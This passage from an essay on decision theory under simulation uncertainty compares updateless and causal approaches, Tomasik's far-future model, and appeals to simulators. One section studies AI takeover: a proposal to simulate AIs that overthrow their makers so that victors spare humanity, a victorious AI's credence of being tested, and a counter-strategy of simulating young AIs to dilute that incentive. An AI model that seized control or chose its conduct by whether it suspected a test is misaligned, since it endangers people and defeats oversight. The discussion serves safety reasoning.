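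A commenter on Matolcsi's post objected that using expected values doesn't remove the problem, because calculating them requires credences about which worlds exist and how much each one counts. These credences enter the EV formula through m_i. Matolcsi agreed that such a prior is necessary, and thinks there could be an objective one. He claims only that credences about location are a poor guide to decisions, even with the right prior. This seems right, but it means that the disputes about measure also apply to importance weighting.

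### What a causal decision theorist needs

A further objection comes from causal decision theory, under which we should judge an act only by its effects. A simulated copy's choice is not an effect of ours, even if the two are certain to match. On this view, we can't choose a policy for everyone at once. We have to consider the effects of our own act, and these depend on where we are, so we need a credence about that after all.

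In simple cases, the causal decision theorist can get that credence from the self-indication assumption, and will then endorse the best policy. Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves this for people who have no memory and can go only on what they currently see. The assumption gives each situation a credence proportional to the expected number of times it arises. If a causal decision theorist with these credences found an act better than the one the policy prescribed, choosing that act slightly more often would raise the policy's expected value, so the policy could not have been the best.

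The reverse does not hold, because a causal decision theorist can also get stuck on a bad policy. Suppose a real person and her simulated copy each decide whether to press a button. The result is worth 2 if both press, 1 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Pressing is the better policy. But if she expects her copy not to press, pressing would reduce the value from 1 to 0, so she doesn't press. Her copy reasons the same way, and each is right about the other. The updateless theory avoids this because it compares the two policies directly.

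In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far this approach can go. They start from Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, since the contents are already fixed.

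But perhaps the predictor works by simulating her. If she is in the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is outside the simulation, taking only that box costs her $1,000. If she gives a credence of one half to being in the simulation, the expected gain from taking only the opaque box rather than both is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This assumes that the simulated person wants the real one to get the money.

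Her credence that she is in the simulation can affect her choice. In another version, the predictor tosses a coin. It simulates her if the coin lands tails, and otherwise fills the box at random. Taking only the opaque box raises her chance of a prize B from 25% to 75%, so this is the best policy whenever B is more than $2,000. The self-indication assumption gives a credence of 1/3 to being in the simulation. A causal decision theorist with this credence follows the best policy, because B/3 is greater than (2/3) × $1,000 exactly when B is more than $2,000. The self-sampling assumption gives a credence of 1/4, and she then takes both boxes unless B is more than $3,000. With a prize of $2,500, taking both boxes lowers her expected winnings by $250.

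Cooper and colleagues also construct such credences for cases that need not involve any simulation. In one example, a woman's twin makes the same choice twice. The twin is as likely to cooperate as she would be if, each time, she ran three simulations of the woman and usually followed the majority. The woman can then give a credence of 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six imagined simulations. These credences reflect where her choice has influence, and are hard to read as beliefs about where she is. A causal decision theorist who adopts them has accepted much of importance weighting.

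The method can fail when another person's behaviour jumps abruptly as one's own probability of choosing an act changes. In some such cases, no reasonable theory of these credences always makes causal decision theory compatible with the best policy. A simulator that runs copies of people and averages the results does not create this kind of jump.

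## Decisions on which the two weightings disagree

If the future of base reality is worth a million units and there are only a thousand simulations, it is clearly better to act as if we were in base reality. The choice is harder when the number of simulations is as large as the value of that future. Brian Tomasik works through this case in *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* and asks whether the chance that we are simulated should make us do more for people and animals alive today.

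### Helping now or shaping the far future

Tomasik argues against the view that our actions matter almost entirely through their effects over billions of years, a view he thinks he held until about 2013. He says most simulations of our time are probably short, because the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones. An attempt to shape the far future achieves nothing in a simulation that ends within decades. But helping someone now works in base reality and in every simulation, because all our copies make the same choice.

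His model compares the two kinds of work using five quantities:

- N is the amount of experience in an average civilisation's future, counted in human life-years;
- E is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two;
- F is the fraction of N that goes into simulating whole planets at our stage;
- T is how much more it matters to influence a year of future experience than a year of present experience;
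- D is a discount for how much harder the far future is to influence.

There are then N × F/E simulated planets for each real one. Far-future work pays off only on the real planet, where it is worth N × T × D. Helping now is worth E on the real planet and E on each simulated one, or E + N × F in total. Dividing the first by the second gives

far-future value ÷ short-term value = T × D / (E/N + F)

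Tomasik sets D at one in 1,000. This combines a factor of ten, because we are poor at telling whether an action will make the far future better or worse, and a factor of a hundred, because later generations may undo what we do. He sets T at 10,000, in case a small part of future experience is enormously more intense than ours. He sets F at one in a million, guessing that one part in 10,000 of future experience goes into ancestor simulations and that 1% of those cover our stage of history. He suggests that E/N might be below 10^−30.

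With no simulations, the ratio would be 10/10^−30, or 10^31 in favour of the far future. With F at one in a million, simulations reduce it by 24 orders of magnitude to 10^7, so the far future is still ten million times more important.

On these figures there are 10^24 simulated planets for each real one, so anyone who acted as if they were in a simulation, because they most probably are, would work only on short-term problems. Tomasik quotes a remark by Michael Vassar that explains why this is a mistake. If you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks they are Napoleon is in a mental institution, because your actions matter a lot if you are right.

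A larger future strengthens the case for far-future work only up to a point, because a larger N also means more simulations. The ratio of the value of far-future work to that of helping now can never exceed T × D/F. Tomasik's estimate of this ratio is ten million, but it falls to a thousand if future experience is no more intense than ours (T = 1). If F is also one in a hundred, helping now is ten times better. Tomasik thinks F could be anything from nearly 1 to below 10^−15, so his estimate only weakly supports far-future work.

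The formula also assumes that simulators run each kind of civilisation in proportion to how common it is, which conflicts with the takeover inference. Suppose simulators run doomed civilisations a thousand times less often than that proportion implies. People who know they are in a doomed civilisation then have a thousandth as many copies to help, and the case for far-future work becomes a thousand times stronger. But if takeover is certain, they may also have much less influence over the far future. If that lowers D by a factor of a thousand, the two effects cancel.

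### When it is uncertain whether simulations exist

Tomasik does the calculation in two ways. In one, he uses the self-sampling assumption to find the chance that he is real, and counts only the effects of his own act. In the other, he adds up the effects of all his copies' acts. Both give the same ratio, but only because he treats F as known.

Suppose instead there is a 99% chance that nobody ever simulates us and a 1% chance that F is one in 1,000. Let T be 1 and D be one in a million, and keep E/N at 10^−30. Far-future work is then worth 10^24 times E on each real planet. Someone who uses the self-sampling assumption and counts only their own act is about 99% sure of being real. To them, far-future work therefore seems about 10^24 times better.

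Someone who counts what all their copies do gets a different answer. With a 1% chance of 10^27 simulated planets for each real one, the expected number is 10^25 per real planet. Helping now is therefore worth 10^25 times E, ten times as much as far-future work. The two people agree about the world and about what is valuable, but they should act differently. A causal decision theorist who uses the self-indication assumption would also favor helping now, because that assumption gives more weight to worlds with more copies.

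Tomasik also takes the second approach. He argues that short-term work can have astronomical effects once we count all our copies, because they repeat the same good deed an astronomical number of times. This answers a common defence of far-future work, which says that our influence on the far future is astronomical if we are real, as we might be, while short-term work can never have astronomical effects. His argument works even if the chance of simulations is only 1% or 0.01%. With his own estimates, however, a 1% chance raises the far future's lead to 10^9, so he would still favour far-future work.

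Anyone who rejects the second approach has to explain why a copy's good deed shouldn't count when the copy is certain to make the same choice. The best answer, from causal decision theory, is that the person choosing doesn't cause the copy's deed. But in the example above, people who reason this way all do worse by their own standards than if they had agreed on a policy in advance.

### Many small simulations or a few large ones

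A simulator could run about seven billion one-person simulations with the computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth. Tomasik calls simulations with a single richly simulated mind "solipsist", and those with a few people in a small area "solipsish". The economist Robin Hanson imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium that a guest from the future attends. If the guest leaves to walk around the city, the simulator erases the partygoers and fills the street with new people.

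Hanson concludes that the possibility of living in a simulation might weaken our motives to save for retirement or to help poor people in Ethiopia, since there may be no retirement and no Ethiopia in our simulation. Smaller simulations can be more numerous, but each has fewer people to help, so there is a trade-off between the number of copies and the impact of each. The best choice depends on the total impact across simulations of all sizes.

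Suppose an evening off is worth one unit to you anywhere, and spending it helping distant strangers is worth 100 units wherever they exist. If there are 20 party-sized simulations for each world with a full population, the evening off is worth 21 units in total and helping is worth 100. The evening off is worth more only if the party-sized simulations outnumber the full worlds by more than 99 to one. In that case, more than 99% of your copies would be in simulations where most of the people they believe in don't exist.

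Tomasik doubts that small simulations are so dominant. A superintelligence that simulates huge numbers of one particular person is probably rarer than one that simulates many different people, and faking someone's friends convincingly is hard without simulating them too. He guesses that there might be 5 or 20 times as many small simulations without wild animals as simulations with them, which would make helping animals somewhat less important but not unimportant.

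Being simulated could also undo some of the good we do. One of Tomasik's examples of short-term work is reducing the number of wild animals, many of which he thinks have short and painful lives. If simulating animals takes most of the computing, a planet with fewer animals needs less of it, and the simulator might run more planets. In his extreme case, there are 10,000 years of animal experience for each year of human experience, and people remove 90% of the animals. A simulator with a fixed computing budget would then run almost ten times as many planets, and total wild-animal suffering would fall by only 0.09%. This offset doesn't occur if the simulator needs only a certain number of runs and uses the spare computing for something with less suffering in it.

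### Whether a simulation can have larger stakes than base reality

In Tomasik's model, far-future work has no value inside a simulation. Some simulations might last a long time, but he points out that a civilisation cannot simulate more future experience than its own computers can produce, and will probably simulate far less. He is also unconvinced that simulated people could affect the far future through what their simulators learn from them, partly because one simulation among a great many has little influence, like one response to a survey of 5,000 people.

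The survey comparison conflicts with the rest of his argument. If all 5,000 people are copies who answer alike, their shared answer decides the result. He counts copies together when they help someone now, so he should also count them together when they inform a simulator. Two of his other reasons are better. It isn't clear which actions would teach the simulators something useful, and they may have values we would not want to serve.

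In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai suggests that simulations could matter far more than this. He assumes that every mathematically possible universe exists. Many universes, including some with vastly more computing resources than we will ever have, would then contain simulations of ours. He thinks we can probably leave some of these simulations. We might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also let us out because they are kind, as part of an acausal trade, or because they want someone to talk to.

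With 10^24 simulated planets for each real one, such exits could be extremely rare and still matter. If one simulation in 10^24 gave its people as much influence over a future as large as ours, simulations would add as much far-future value as base reality does. If the outer universe were a million times richer, one in 10^30 would be enough.

Richer universes should not necessarily dominate our decisions, because a universe with a million times the resources could also run a million times as many simulations that have no exit. Helping people now would be effective in all of those simulations, so the balance between the two kinds of work might not change. The argument also requires us to know which actions make leaving more likely. Several of Dai's routes probably need a civilisation that survives and becomes much more capable, which someone who expected to be real would also want.

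### An AI that may be in a test

An AI that has just defeated its makers faces a similar decision. In 2024, Matolcsi proposed that civilisations that keep control of their AI should simulate AIs that take over, and reward the ones that let their makers live. The reward would be real resources spent on whatever the AI values. An AI that has taken over could not tell whether its victory was real, so it would have a reason to spare the people it had defeated.

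Suppose that half of all civilisations lose control to an AI, and that each civilisation that keeps control simulates two AI takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for each real one, so an AI that has just taken over should be two-thirds sure that it is simulated.

The plan doesn't need a credence that high, because it asks for so little. The defeated people would keep something like one planet, and Matolcsi imagines the survivors paying about ten planets in return. Say that the AI's credence in being simulated is q, and that giving up a simulated planet costs it nothing it values. It should accept if

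q × 10 > (1 − q) × 1

which is true whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

A high chance of takeover weakens the plan because it leaves fewer survivors to offer planets on behalf of more defeated civilisations. If p is the chance of takeover, there are p/(1 − p) real victorious AIs for each survivor. Each survivor therefore has to offer more than p/(1 − p) planets in total to make it worthwhile for every one of those AIs to give up one planet. The table also shows how confident a victorious AI should be that it is simulated if each survivor runs a million simulations.

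| Civilisations that keep control | Real planets saved per survivor | Smallest payment per survivor, in planets | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | about a million | about a million | 50% |
| 1 in 2^75 | about 4 × 10^22 | about 4 × 10^22 | practically zero |

Survivors can raise the credence by running more simulations, but this doesn't increase the resources they can offer. Soares chose 2^75 because, at that ratio, a surviving civilisation would have to give up its whole universe in exchange for one star for each defeated civilisation.

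Soares objects that the simulations are irrelevant, because a sensible AI would look at how much the survivors offer and how common they are, and ignore how many simulations they run. Matolcsi agrees that an AI that maximises expected value would be indifferent between a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each and one simulation with a reward of ten million planets. But he thinks the first AI to take over might not reason this way.

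Suppose that one civilisation in 1,000 survives. With one simulation per survivor, the AI's credence in being simulated is 0.1%, and with a million simulations it is 99.9%. In both cases, accepting the offer means giving up 999 real planets for a total reward of ten million. An AI that weights by stakes accepts in both cases, while one that acts as if its most probable situation were certain accepts only in the second. Running many simulations can therefore persuade both kinds of AI, and Matolcsi expects the computing to be a small part of the total resources needed.

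In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq points out that the AI could respond, after winning, by simulating many young AIs in the same position and rewarding none of them for mercy. Suppose that 1% of civilisations survive and each survivor runs a million simulations, an average of 10,000 for each civilisation that reached this stage. If each victorious AI also runs a million, a young AI should be about 99% sure that it is not in a simulation run by survivors.

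This works on an AI that relies on credences alone. But the survivors still offer 100,000 planets in total across their 10,000 simulations, in exchange for 0.99 real ones, so an AI that weights by stakes should still accept. The victorious AI would have to offer a larger reward for killing people than the survivors offer for sparing them. Matolcsi thinks the survivors would be hard to outbid, because some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not.

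A related objection is that an AI knows nothing about its simulators, so they could as easily want it to kill its makers as to spare them. Opposite rewards would cancel if they were equally likely and equally large. They probably aren't, because evolved species have an obvious reason to reward mercy, and few others have a reason to reward killing. Matolcsi also expects that the first simulators a young AI thinks of will be its makers' descendants.

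### Who would pay for mercy

Soares's main objection concerns who would provide the resources to rescue us. The people most likely to care about us are those whose history separated from ours just before the takeover, but if the outcome was already settled by then, nearly all of them are dead too. The broadest group of possible rescuers is all the evolved species that survive anywhere, which may be numerous but would have an enormous number of careless strangers to rescue. Between these extremes, the survivors become more numerous as they become less like us.

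Matolcsi replies that the reasoning shouldn't start from the last minute. Two years from now, he argues, most histories that begin today will contain someone with his memories, and the survivors among them will want to save the others. The ratio of saved to lost worlds among these histories is therefore what matters to him. Greenblatt is willing to rely on strangers. He guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that a hundred-millionth of an AI's expected resources would be enough to keep it from killing people. Even if evolved life controlled only one part in 1,000, providing this everywhere would take about one part in 100,000 of evolved life's resources.

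The survivors also have to keep their side of the bargain. Matolcsi wants to commit to the scheme now, because he worries that his future self, safe and a million years old, will see ten planets for one as a bad deal. Dai doubts that anything we do today could bind that future self. He compares the commitment to a child's promise to spend all his future money on comic books, which he ignores as an adult. Matolcsi answers that an adult probably would keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Dai replies that money matters less to us the more we have, but people who want to turn every resource into something good may miss even a tiny fraction. Shlegeris would commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme later, because acausal trade could be dangerous.

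Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that simulating an AI millions of times to influence it is mostly a distraction from ordinary acausal trade. He also warns that more mature superintelligences might retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones. Matolcsi denies that he is fooling anyone, since he offers AIs a deal that is good for them. If it is a deal, the plan depends on the survivors' resources and their willingness to spend them on it. If takeover is as close to universal as Soares fears, running more simulations cannot make up for the lack of survivors.

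### Appeals to the simulators

People can also try to influence their own simulators. In their open letter, Miller and Turchin ask the AI that they think is simulating us not to turn us off, and to make us more intelligent. They assume that it has no morals, so they offer it something in return. They offer to look for its blind spots, which they compare to the way Go programs like AlphaZero can blunder when somebody adds one or two meaningless stones to the board. They also offer practice in diplomacy, and suggest that civilisations with aligned AI might reward it for treating us well. If it intends to end the simulation anyway, they ask for a short time with better minds and more information to make a stronger case.

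Sceptics say that such appeals require much more than our being simulated, because the simulators must also be listening and be open to persuasion. They add that simulators who cared about our welfare would probably not have put us here, although this objection is weaker against a letter addressed to an AI that cares only about its own interests.

Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) gives some reason to think that simulators might be listening to us. It responds to a newspaper article that advised against testing whether we are simulated, in case the simulators noticed our discovery and ended the simulation. They could notice only if they had something that monitors us, which the post says we should expect them to have anyway. But a monitor that checks which AI we build would not necessarily read letters we write to the simulators.

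One reader asked Miller and Turchin whether a superintelligence could fail to work out the letter's contents by itself. They replied that it could, because it may be running trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignoring almost all the details. If so, it is less likely to be paying attention to the letter, but the letter is more likely to tell it something new. They think writing the letter slightly raises the chance that the superintelligence notices the argument.

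The reader's deeper objection was that a simulator studying what real civilisations do can't grant our requests openly, because real civilisations get no such help and the simulation would stop representing them. Any favours would have to go to people in places that no journalist or scientist would ever document. Making everyone more intelligent, as the letter asks, would ruin the experiment unless the simulator had already learned what it wanted.

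An appeal to the simulators takes little effort, but that is not enough to justify it, because it could do harm as well as good and nobody has evidence about which is more likely. If writing a letter takes a day and could win its author another century of life, the possible benefit alone would justify writing it if it succeeded in more than about one in 36,500 of the places where somebody writes it. But the letter could also persuade a simulator that the run is no longer representative and should stop early.

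### Following the same policy either way

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, apparently wrote a comment under *Our Reality* arguing that none of this should change what we do. The comment answers a question addressed to him. He had tweeted a similar idea, but he doesn't take it very seriously, because it depends on many assumptions and he distrusts reasoning about which observer one is. He also expects a useful simulation to share the physics of base reality, so he would follow roughly the same policy either way.

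Another commenter gives a better reason for the same conclusion. Simulators would simulate us because our decisions match those of people who influence huge amounts of resources, so we should act as we would want those people to act. This argument does not depend on physics, but it applies only to people who care mainly about the long-term future. The commenter allows that someone who cares only about their own short-term experiences can just enjoy themselves.

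Two worlds with identical physics can still call for different policies, because the same act can have different consequences if one world is going to end and the other is not. One commenter in the discussion, who thinks that escaping the simulation could be worth more than anything we do in base reality, also worries that its owners may turn it off or delete people who come too close to discovering it. Another reader fears that the simulator will shut us down even if we succeed in aligning AI, since it will have its answer.

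The fear of being deleted for knowing too much is the weaker of the two. As someone replied, people in real civilisations at our stage also come to believe they are simulated, and this belief may affect which AI they build. A simulator that wants accurate results therefore has to let simulated people hold that belief too.

The two weightings could disagree about pausing AI development if the simulator ends each run once the fate of AI is settled. One proposal in the thread is to pause because the simulator would then have to wait, so a ten-year pause would give everyone in every simulation ten more years. In base reality, the value of a pause depends mainly on whether it makes takeover less likely. Someone who thinks it does should support a pause on both grounds. Someone who thinks it would make takeover slightly more likely has to weigh the added risk to the real future against ten more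 years in every simulation, and with enough simulations, the extra years could matter more.

But the extra years may not be a net gain. A simulator with a fixed amount of computing power could simulate fewer planets if each simulation ran longer, just as it could simulate more planets if they had fewer animals. With fewer but longer simulations, the total number of simulated years would stay about the same, although fewer people would see their world end.

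Another reader noticed that if simulators prefer histories whose outcome is uncertain, they will simulate us less if we make our outcome predictable. Suppose we could adopt a policy that cut our chance of takeover from 50% to 1%. Under Neyman's rule, a simulator that wanted only to know how often takeover happens, and that recognised civilisations with this policy, would run about a fifth as many simulations of them, or about 200 instead of 1,000.

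Someone who wants as many copies of themselves as possible might prefer to keep the odds of takeover even. But if each simulation is worth one unit and a real future without takeover is worth a million, the safer policy gains 490,000 units in base reality and loses 800 in simulations. The loss would exceed the gain only if the simulator would otherwise have run more than about 600,000 simulations of us. Even then, the loss matters only to someone who values copies of their own civilisation above other simulated people, because the simulator can use the spare runs to simulate somebody else.
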